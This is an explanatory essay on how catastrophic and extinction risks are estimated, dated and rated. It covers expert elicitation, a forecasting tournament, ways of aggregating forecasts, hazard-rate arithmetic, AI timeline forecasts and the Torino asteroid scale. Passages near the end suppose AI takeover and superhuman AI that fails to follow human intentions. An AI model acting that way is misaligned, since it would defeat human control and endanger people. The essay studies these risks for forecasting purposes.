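Structured elicitation is meant to improve experts' judgements before they are combined. RAND developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi technique, in the 1950s. A facilitator puts the same questions to a panel, then circulates a summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The summary is anonymous, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Experts with extreme answers have to justify them. Everyone may then revise their answers, and the process repeats for one or more further rounds.

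In a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts argue with one another directly, then submit their final estimates anonymously, without being pushed towards consensus.

The questioner can also improve experts' answers during the interview. In unpublished work from 2018, Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. Several disputed that this could ever happen. He pointed to other natural events with catastrophic effects, asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different, and asked the specialists to describe what such a pathogen would have to be like. By the end only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health services would always stop it in time. That answer is more useful than a bare zero because other people can examine the assumption behind it. However, Manheim's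 questions may have pushed the specialists towards the answer he wanted, which is hard to rule out when the questioner argues back.

Other methods give some experts more weight than others. Organisers using Roger Cooke's "classical" method first ask each expert questions whose answers are known or soon will be, then give more weight to those who come closer. In several studies this has done better than a simple average. Organisers have no comparable test questions for extinction, though. They could test people on AI milestones a year or two away, but nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts about the end of the century. Bamber and Aspinall, who studied sea-level rise, asked the same experts the same question two years apart to see whose answers were stable. But an expert who has learned something new will look as unreliable as one who guessed both times.

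Beard and colleagues wanted researchers to use structured elicitation more, especially for AI, where most surveys had been simple polls. The method's main weakness is that panel members influence one another. Some will soften their views to avoid spoiling an agreement, but open debate can also push a group towards extremes. The method is also slow and expensive, and the organisers still have to choose the experts.

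### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament combined structured debate with rewards for accuracy. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes three further stages. Participants discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then revised their answers. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second debate. Finally, participants saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments and could revise once more. Many spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

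Nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, so the organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. They also rewarded participants who predicted other people's forecasts well and those who wrote persuasive arguments.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the tournament was designed in the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would make the two groups' estimates converge. But the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was still 6%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters.

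Karger and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with participants weighing evidence impartially. They think it fits better with participants looking for support for what they already believed, on questions where no result would embarrass them for decades. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

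Some participants gave more mundane reasons in the comments on the institute's announcement. They had to argue in written threads, where a reply could take more than a week and colleagues' notes were often hasty. One spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question and had forgotten most of the reasoning by the time feedback arrived. Another wanted to set up calls. The tournament is therefore good evidence that four months of comment threads do not settle this disagreement, but much weaker evidence that it cannot be settled at all.

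Events may not settle the disagreement soon either. The people most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so most of the outcomes they can check in the next few years will not favour one side. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This does not necessarily support the superforecasters, because predicting what peers think is a different skill from predicting events, and may come more easily to people whose own views are typical of the group.

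Readers can also overestimate the precision of the published medians. The institute's 95% confidence intervals for extinction are narrow, with upper limits only two to five times the lower ones, but they describe uncertainty about each group's median estimate. A group whose members all wrote "1%" would produce a very narrow interval, however unsure each of them was. Some groups were also small, with only 14 of the experts specialising in biosecurity.

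A disagreement of this size does not always affect a decision. *The Returns to Science* used the forecasts to ask whether faster scientific progress was worth the added danger from engineered pandemics. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance, and experts a 10.25% chance, that by 2100 an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. In the model its author preferred, a year of science was worth having unless it exposed people to an extra yearly death risk above about 0.12%. The two groups' forecasts implied an extra risk of between 0.002% and 0.04%, so the benefits of science outweighed the danger whichever group was right. However, this version of the model assumes that science has no effect on the chance of extinction, and the groups' disagreement matters most for extinction.

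The first check on the forecasts came in 2025. Experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that they erred differently. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters only 9.7%. On green technology, the experts were further off:

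| | Superforecasters | Experts | Actual, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Their better record on AI therefore need not reflect special insight into it. Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue". Such rules are hard to beat over two or three years, because most dramatic events do not happen in that time, but they help little in estimating whether one will happen by 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The AI figures are also old, since participants made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month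 before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of an event, have the same payment problem, because a winning bet on extinction is worthless. Beard and colleagues suggest markets on related events that people would survive, such as a large asteroid passing closer than the Moon.

### Combining the answers

The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's on the questions resolved by 2025. For very small probabilities, however, the choice of average can matter more than the choice of forecasters. If three people put a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the median is 1% but the mean is about 7%.

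- The mean is (0.1 + 1 + 20) / 3, or about 7.0%.
- The median, the middle answer, is 1%.
- For the geometric mean of odds, each probability *p* becomes odds of *p* / (1 − *p*), which gives 0.001001, 0.0101 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is about 0.0136, and converting back gives a probability of about 1.3%.

The mean is more than five times the geometric figure. If the most worried forecaster raises their estimate from 20% to 40%, the mean nearly doubles to 13.7%, the geometric figure rises to 1.9%, and the median does not change. If the least worried lowers theirs from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean hardly changes but the geometric figure drops to 0.3%. A single answer of exactly 0%, like LeCun's, would make the geometric figure zero regardless of the other answers.

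The best way to combine the three estimates depends on why the rater thinks they differ. A rater who thinks one of them is correct, but has no idea which, should use the mean, because each estimate then has a one-in-three chance of being right. A rater who thinks all three are noisy guesses at the same quantity has reason to prefer the median or the geometric mean, which keep one large guess from dominating the result.

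Published forecasts show the same spread. In July 2019, forecasts of human extinction by 2100 on the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 1% and a mean of 8%, according to *Fixed typos*, an edit to a public collection of forecasts. By March 2026 the mean had fallen to 5%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)*, which describes the event as extinction or near-extinction. Comparing the 2019 median with the 2026 mean would wrongly suggest that the estimated risk had risen fivefold.

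Some forecasters then "extremise" the combined figure, moving it further from 50%. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives Philip Tetlock's example, in which ten advisers each tell a president that a raid has a 70% chance of success. The president should put the chance at 70% if all ten have read the same file, but much higher if each has separate evidence. Starting from even odds, two independent reports of 70% combine to about 84%.

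Extremising is risky for extinction forecasts because combining separate evidence can move an estimate towards 50%. Suppose everyone would have put the probability of a threat at 0.1% before looking into it, and two people with separate evidence now say 1%. Each has found reason to multiply the odds by about ten, so their combined evidence supports an estimate of about 9%. A formula that pushed their answers away from 50% would wrongly move the estimate below 1%. The tournament's participants had also spent months reading one another's arguments, which weakens the case for treating their evidence as separate.

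Combining estimates for separate steps can also introduce errors. Suppose three people estimate the chance that superintelligent AI will arrive and the chance that it would then cause extinction. The first answers 90% and 10%, the second 50% and 2%, and the third 10% and 20%. The medians are 50% and 10%, which multiply to 5%. But multiplying each person's two answers gives 9%, 1% and 2%, with a median of 2%. A survey that asks about each step separately should therefore multiply each person's answers before taking the median.

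### The Stern Review's 0.1%

One of the most widely repeated figures for human extinction comes from the *Stern Review*, which used none of these methods. Nicholas Stern led this 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British Treasury. The review saw only one sound ethical reason to give the welfare of future generations less weight than our own, which was that those generations might never exist. It therefore multiplied welfare *t* years ahead by e^(−δ*t*), the probability that humanity survives that long if the yearly hazard rate is δ.

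The Stern Review set δ, the annual risk of extinction, at 0.1% to account for shocks unconnected with climate policy, such as a meteorite. At that rate, the chance of surviving a century is e^(−0.1), or 90.5%, which leaves a 9.5% chance of extinction. The review remarked that this "seems high", because it would be remarkable for humanity to have lasted so long at such a rate. The chance of surviving even 10,000 years would be about 1 in 22,000. Beard and colleagues classify the figure as an opinion given without clear reasoning.

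Rowe and Beard distinguish estimates made "in context", to decide how to spend resources on a risk, from those made for other purposes, such as setting a discount rate. The second kind is easy to misuse, as happened in 2016 with a figure the Stern Review had used in setting its discount rate. In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) wrote that the Review had "suggested" a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction. A full-page pull quote called the figure an "estimate" and added that, if it was right, a typical person was over five times more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash. *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), a risk-communication specialist's reply to a journalist, traces the error to that change of wording.

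The Stern Review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, roughly nine times an American's yearly chance of dying in a car crash (1 in 9,395, or about 0.01%). On 29 April 2016 The Atlantic published an article based on this comparison. Two days later *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, a summary by HughPickens.com on the news site Slashdot, described the 0.1% as the risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war. The Stern Review had used the figure to cover shocks unrelated to climate policy.

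A critic on Tumblr then pointed out that Stern's figure was a modelling assumption. The Global Priorities Project, the Oxford group behind the report, published an erratum that accepted the main point and linked to the critique. It also got The Atlantic to correct the article, but the correction gave the figure as a ".01 chance", which is ten times too high. Cook (2016) reported the retreat on 8 May in *The end is nigh!*

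Other outlets kept the comparison. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) repeated it on its site in July. Geier (2016), in *Don't Worry About Car Crashes*, had reported it in Fortune on 4 May. That article presented the 0.1% as something the Stern Review's authors believed, and converted a 1 in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a crash to 1.2% instead of 0.8%. Fortune's page still had both errors, with no correction, in April 2026.

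## Attaching a date to a threat

The Stern Review's 0.1% was a chance per year. Many raters put a date beside a threat instead, and a date can mean any of four things:

- It can be the average wait for an event that recurs, such as the 15,000 years or so between supereruptions.
- It can be the even-odds year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. AI forecasters usually report this one.
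- It can be the year a technology becomes able to cause the harm. Turchin and Denkenberger (2017), in *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale*, thought that within ten to thirty years someone might be able to release many engineered viruses at once.
- It can be the last year in which people can start preventive work and still finish in time.

These dates may be decades or millennia apart for a single threat, and some may not exist. A volcanic eruption, for example, has no date by which a technology must mature.

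### A steady yearly chance

"Now" and "at any time" describe a hazard rate rather than a date. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Both terms apply to any threat whose present rate is above zero, including accidental nuclear war and a supereruption.

With a constant hazard rate *h*, the chance within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*, the formula that turned Ord's one in six into a yearly figure. Two more formulas give times:

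- The average wait is 1/*h* years.
- The even-odds point is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *h*) years away, or about 0.69/*h* when *h* is small.

Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance of a 10% shortfall in world food production at about 1% a year. The causes they include are eruptions, medium-sized impacts, regional nuclear war, abrupt climate change and extreme weather that ruins several major harvests at once. At that rate, the chance of at least one such shortfall within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The average wait is 100 years, but the chance reaches 50% after about 69 years, because a few very long waits pull the average up. Anyone who takes "once a century" to mean "in about a hundred years" will therefore probably expect the event too late.

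If a threat has the same chance of occurring every year, the most likely year for it to first occur is always the next one. At 1% a year, the chance is 1% for next year but only about 0.5% (0.99^68 × 1%) for year 69, because 68 years must first pass without the event. "Next year" is therefore the best single guess for every such threat, however unlikely, so this guess can't help rank them.

When a threat's annual rate is uncertain, its date is very uncertain. For accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, Turchin and Denkenberger quote a range of 0.02% to 7% a year from the fault-tree study by Barrett and his co-authors. Rowe and Beard reported a lower minimum for the same study. The table converts both ends of the range to dates, with the 1% food shortfall listed between them.

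| Yearly chance | Average wait | Even-odds point | Chance within 5 years | Chance within a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 5,000 years | about 3,500 years | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 100 years | 69 years | 4.9% | 63% |
| 7% | 14 years | just under 10 years | 30% | 99.9% |

A rater who thinks the top and bottom rates equally likely should average the two chances for the century, which gives 51%. Averaging the yearly rates first gives about 3.5% a year, or 97% over a century.

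If the yearly chance of an event is known and constant, years without the event don't change the estimate. After 69 years without a food shortfall, the date by which one is as likely as not is still 69 years away. If the yearly chance is uncertain, years without the event lower the estimate. For the rater who began with equal odds on a yearly chance of 0.02% and 7%, twenty years without a nuclear war would cut the probability assigned to the 7% rate from 50% to 19%, and the expected yearly chance would fall from 3.5% to about 1.3%.

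### Rates that change

Constant rates suit natural hazards best. Turchin and Denkenberger apply recurrence intervals only to natural risks, which have a background frequency. They argue that the risks from new technologies such as AI and synthetic biology may grow exponentially, and that no single yearly figure can represent such a risk. The chance within *n* years then depends on each year's rate:

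1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ)

Suppose a technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year of its first decade, and that this yearly chance doubles every decade. The table compares this rising risk with a steady 1% a year.

| Chance of a catastrophe within | Steady 1% a year | 0.1% a year, doubling each decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 30 years | 26% | 6.8% |
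| 60 years | 45% | 47% |
| 70 years | 51% | 73% |

The two threats reach even odds at similar times, after 69 years for the steady one and 61 for the growing one. But the steady threat is almost ten times as dangerous over the next ten years, while the growing one is five times as dangerous in the seventh decade. An analyst who assumed that the technology's annual risk would stay at its initial 0.1% would put the seventy-year risk at 7% instead of 73%.

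The yearly risk can also fall. If a technology carries a 1% yearly risk for twenty years, until defences improve enough to remove it, the total risk is 18%. There is no year by which such a threat has a 50% chance of having happened, because it will probably never happen. Respondents have no good way to express this in a survey that asks for the year without first asking whether the event will happen at all.

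One threat's date can affect another's probability. Turchin and Denkenberger rated synthetic biology higher partly because it might become dangerous before AI or nanotechnology, and an early catastrophe could kill everyone before the later threats arrived. That reasoning depends on which technology arrives first, and recent AI forecasts, described below, make the order doubtful.

### When prevention has to start

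Turchin and Denkenberger consider the timing of a disaster less important than the timing of the measures against it. Extreme global warming would probably come only at the end of this century, but cutting emissions now would reduce it. Sorting threats by the date of the damage would put it near the bottom of the list and overlook the value of acting early.

The latest safe starting date is the year protection must be ready, minus the years it takes to prepare. Suppose one danger will arrive in 2045 and its remedy takes fifteen years to build, while another will arrive in 2035 and its remedy takes one year. Work on the 2045 danger must begin by 2030, while work on the 2035 danger can wait until 2034.

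Turchin and Denkenberger propose three time bands:

- "Now" is for a catastrophe that has started or may start at any moment, as during the Cuban missile crisis.
- "Near mode" is roughly the next five years. The term comes from Robin Hanson, who found that people think realistically about the near future and more speculatively about the distant one. Their example was the tension with North Korea in 2017.
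- "Next 2–3 decades" is about the length of a working life. People may expect to suffer such a catastrophe themselves, or to answer for having predicted it wrongly. AI that matches human abilities fell into this band because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, had recently raised its estimate of the chance that such AI would appear around 2035.

A threat in the five-year band may move up one level on their colour scale, and the top colour is reserved for "now".

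The two authors intend the bands to show when to intervene, but they sort their own examples mostly by when the event might happen. AI is in the third band because it might arrive then, although research to make it safe might have to begin much sooner. The "now" band has the same weakness as the phrase "at any moment", which also applies to a supereruption. The missile crisis belongs in the "now" band because the chance of war was unusually high for two weeks, so raters need a threshold for "unusually high".

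They also warn against giving near-term threats too much priority, because smaller, more urgent dangers will always compete for attention with larger, later ones. They make an exception for emergencies such as the missile crisis or the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, where a short, overwhelming effort need not hold back long-term work. Yet they advise preventing near-term risks first when money is short, because a civilisation that survives will probably have more resources and knowledge later. That advice is sound only for work that can wait, since extra money in 2040 will not help a fifteen-year programme that had to begin in 2030.

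### How the wording moves the date

Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities can shift by decades with the wording of the question. The research group AI Impacts has run several surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked most of their 352 respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked the rest when machines could do the same for every occupation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but respondents gave a 50% chance of machines reaching this level for every task within 45 years and for every occupation within 122 years.

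The gap persisted in later surveys, as figures from the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* show.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, say they do not know why respondents gave a later date for occupations than for tasks. They point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to think of one of the last jobs that machines would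 take over. Thinking of a job that is very hard to automate may have led respondents to give a later date.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked, even for the same milestone. The researchers asked half the respondents for the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance by certain fixed years. A consistent person would give compatible answers to both, but in 2023 the 50% point for "every task" was 17 years away (about 2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years away (about 2057) with fixed years. Nobody has established which format is more accurate, so the researchers combine them, which gives the published date of 2047.

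The 17-year difference between formats is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023. The shift was probably still real, since the researchers also found a significant one among people who had answered in the same format. But anyone comparing two surveys that used different formats could easily mistake an effect of the wording for a change in opinion.

Forecasts also varied by where respondents had taken their first degree. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected machines to master every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74.

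### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, revised its dates several times in 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), director Daniel Kokotajlo moved the date by which he sees a 50% chance of an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term means an AI system so capable that a company using it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

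In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they changed their method. They had been extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite length would. They now preferred to extend a trend in "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus one takes to double, then project that growth until uplift reaches the level an automated coder would provide.

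The new method still requires choosing a threshold. Suppose uplift is 1.5 and uplift minus one doubles every six months. Engineers would work five times as fast after eighteen months and seventeen times as fast after thirty, so setting the threshold at seventeen instead of five would make the forecast date a year later.

The larger revision came in November. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI's contribution. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

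All the authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would then prefer having only AI researchers to having the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. Their methods give dates for the AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they warn that they wrote the update quickly and may have made modelling errors.

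The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a different milestone. In April and May, the institute asked its panel when most panel members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much as human labour.

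| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Panel majority agrees that AGI exists | Median 2047, if it happens before 2100 |

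The panel's dates assume that the agreement comes before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The median date of 2050 therefore corresponds to an overall chance of 40%, half of 80%, and the upper quartile, 2065, corresponds to 60%. If the chance rises evenly between those years, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

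Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2027 and 2050. An AI system could take over AI research before it could do every office job cheaply, and the panel's members might take years to agree that it had. But top-expert-dominating AI is close to the institute's AGI, and the groups disagree about when it will arrive. The experts' lower quartile is 2039, which amounts to an overall chance of about 20% by that year. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give at least a 35% chance by the end of 2027.

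Recent experience suggests earlier dates than the panel's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In the institute's own survey, for example, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel also answered months before METR's report on Anthropic.

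Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 had predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so a good short-term record does not show whose long-term date is right.

The main evidence for 2027 is also hard to check. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can mark. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google suggesting that AI completes much shorter tasks in everyday work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than the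 *AI 2027* scenario implied. Anthropic has released less detail, so Naam makes little use of its data. His evidence and METR's therefore mostly concern different companies, and both could be right about the companies they describe.

### From arrival to harm

None of the dates in the table is the date of a catastrophe. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* on the blog thezvi, distinguishes several events that people date when they discuss AI "timelines", including the arrival of a capability, the first large effect on the physical world, a visible takeover by AI and the death of everyone. He adds a "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This date matters most for prevention, and it could pass well before anyone saw a disaster.

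Some people date the harm itself. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster that kills very many people, or the overthrow of the government, within six months. The magazine calls this date an outlier and reports that most people who share his concerns think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away. "Reasonable chance" is not a numerical probability, so readers cannot compare his warning with the figures from the 2022 tournament.

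An earlier arrival date for very capable AI does not alone make a catastrophe this century more likely. Suppose such AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it arrives, a 5% chance of soon causing a catastrophe. The combined chance is 4% whether arrival is expected in 2030 or 2050. The date changes this figure only if having less time to prepare raises the 5%. Lifland and colleagues think it does, because they do not expect companies to be able to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably follow human intentions by 2027.

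Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that a plan for AI should work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. The median date is a poor basis for such a plan. On the panel experts' figures, the median date for AGI is 2050, but a ten-year safety programme that must be finished before the chance of AGI reaches about 20% has to begin by 2029. That start date falls in Turchin and Denkenberger's five-year band. On the AI Futures Project's figures, it is already too late for a ten-year programme, and the project calls for a pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier AI development.

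## Assigning a level

As well as estimating a threat's likelihood, harm and timing, most raters combine the three into a level, which may be a word, a colour or a number, because ministers and voters remember "orange" more easily than a range of probabilities. This requires rules for what goes into the level, where one level ends and the next begins, and when to change a threat's level. Astronomers have worked out these rules more fully than anyone else.

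### The Torino scale

Richard Binzel, an astronomer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, devised the Torino scale for asteroids and comets that might hit Earth within the next century. The International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. In *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000), Binzel describes the scale's two inputs, the probability of a collision and the energy it would release, which together give a whole number from 0 to 10. The table condenses NASA's published descriptions of the levels.

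| Level | Colour | Possible collision | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Chance effectively zero, or object too small to do much damage | None |
| 1 | Green | Extremely unlikely | No cause for public concern |
| 2 | Yellow | Very unlikely, after a somewhat close pass | Astronomers should pay attention |
| 3 | Yellow | At least 1% chance of local destruction | The public and officials should pay attention if it is under ten years away |
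| 4 | Yellow | At least 1% chance of regional devastation | As for level 3 |
| 5 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation | Governments may need to plan if it is under ten years away |
| 6 | Orange | Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe | Governments may need to plan if it is under thirty years away |
| 7 | Orange | Unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe | Countries should plan together |
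| 8 | Red | Certain, with local destruction | |
| 9 | Red | Certain, with regional devastation | |
| 10 | Red | Certain, with a global climatic catastrophe | |

Fixed boundaries separate most of the levels. An object that would release less than one megaton of energy (equivalent to a million tonnes of TNT) gets a 0 however likely it is to hit. The meteor that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 injured about 1,500 people, but it released only about half a megaton, so it would have rated 0 even if astronomers had seen it coming. If the chance of impact is between 1% and 99%, an object gets level 3 for 1 to 100 megatons, level 4 or 5 for 100 to 100,000 megatons, and level 7 for anything larger. A collision counts as "certain" if its chance is at least 99%.

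Below 1%, the boundaries slope, so that a larger object needs a smaller chance to reach the same level. If *E* is the energy in megatons and *p* the probability, the line between levels 1 and 2 is

*E*² × *p*³ = 0.01

An asteroid of about 3,200 megatons with a 0.1% chance of hitting lies on this line, as does one of 3.2 million megatons with a 0.001% chance. Multiplying likelihood by harm gives 3.2 megatons for the first and 32 for the second, which would make the second ten times as dangerous. Binzel's formula gives likelihood more weight. Other weightings would be just as defensible, and Binzel wrote that there is no unique or perfect way to reduce a problem with several dimensions to a scale with one.

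The level does not depend on the date of the encounter. Binzel wanted astronomers to always report the date with the level to show how urgent it was, and much of the advice in the table depends on the date. A level 3 encounter next year therefore calls for a different reaction from one in 2090. Specialists also use the Palermo scale, which takes account of time. It compares an object's chance of hitting with the background chance that anything at least as large will hit before the same date. A score of 0 means the two chances are equal, and a score of 2 means the object's chance is a hundred times the background chance.

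In 2005 astronomers rewrote the descriptions of the levels after critics complained that the originals frightened people. Level 1 went from "events meriting careful monitoring" to "normal". Binzel said that the calculations were "still exactly the same", according to Universe Today.

### The asteroid 2024 YR4

Only three known objects have ever risen above level 1. The asteroid Apophis reached level 4 for a few days in 2004, and 2004 VD17 reached level 2 for three months in 2006 (Deen and Lam, 2026, *2024 YR4*). The third was 2024 YR4, which was discovered with a telescope in Chile on 27 December 2024. Monitoring centres in Europe and the United States soon calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It had reached level 1 by the end of 2024, as a few asteroids do every year (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*).

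On 27 January 2025, every centre's estimate of the chance of impact passed 1%, the threshold for level 3, according to a presentation by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025). Two days later, the network issued its first official notification of a potential impact, and the European Space Agency put the chance at 1.2% (ESA, 2025). The later figures below come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025).

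| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth | Torino level |
|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.2% (ESA) | 3 |
| Early February | 2.3% (NASA) | 3 |
| 18 February | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) | 3 |
| 19 February | 1.5% (NASA) | 3 |
| 20 February | 0.28% (NASA) | 1, by the scale's formula |
| 24–25 February | 0.004% (NASA), 0.001% (ESA) | 0 |

The chance rose before it fell because each new observation shortened the strip of space in which the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. Earth covered a small part of the strip at first, and a growing share as the strip shrank, as long as Earth stayed inside it. If every point on a strip a million kilometres long were equally likely, Earth, which is about 12,700 km across, would cover 1.3% of it. Shortening the strip to 400,000 km would raise the figure to 3.2%. Once the strip no longer includes Earth, the chance drops to zero.

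A level that later falls to 0 was not necessarily a mistake. Of asteroids with a 3.1% chance of hitting, about 31 in 32 should miss. NASA warns in its description of level 3 that new observations will most likely return the object to 0. Binzel says in Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Riskiest Asteroid Ever’ Is No Longer a Threat* that 2024 YR4 returned to 0 because its chance of hitting fell below 1 in 1,000, the threshold for objects less than about 100 metres across.

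The level was less informative about increases in risk. In early February, IAWN expected the chance of impact to fall below 0.1%, but in its worst case the chance would exceed 20% by the time the asteroid faded from view in April. Level 3 covers every chance from 1% to 99% for an asteroid of this size, so officials following only the level would have missed a rise to 20%.

The level also would not have reflected how little time was left to act. Astronomers could not have observed the asteroid again until 2028, which Deen and Lam consider too late to prepare a mission to deflect it. Binzel had feared such a wait and was "pleasantly surprised" that the question was settled in weeks.

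Apophis shows how the other input, harm, affects the level. Its chance of hitting peaked at almost 3%, close to the peak for 2024 YR4. But Apophis is about 375 metres across and 2024 YR4 is between 40 and 90, so Apophis has roughly 70 to 800 times the volume. The difference in harm raised its level by only one, from 3 to 4. The levels are ordinal, so a single step can cover a large difference in harm.

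The Torino scale also covers only collisions with Earth, so it could not rate any danger from asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Moon. After astronomers ruled out an Earth impact, they still gave the asteroid about a 4% chance of striking the Moon, and Deen and Lam cite an analysis suggesting that the debris could be a hazard to Earth. According to WorldAtlas, James Webb Space Telescope observations from February 2026 ruled out a lunar impact too.

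### Six colours for every threat

Turchin and Denkenberger modelled their scale on Binzel's Torino scale, which rates one object at a time. Their scale is meant to cover any threat to humanity, and it rates a whole class of events, such as all asteroid impacts. Its colours correspond to the chance of human extinction over the next hundred years. Turchin and Denkenberger matched each colour to a level of effort from Tonn and Stiefel's classification.

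| Colour | Chance of extinction per century | Matching action | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives and deployment programmes | An asteroid like the one linked to the end of the dinosaurs |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax, and major public investment | A supereruption the size of Toba |
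| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
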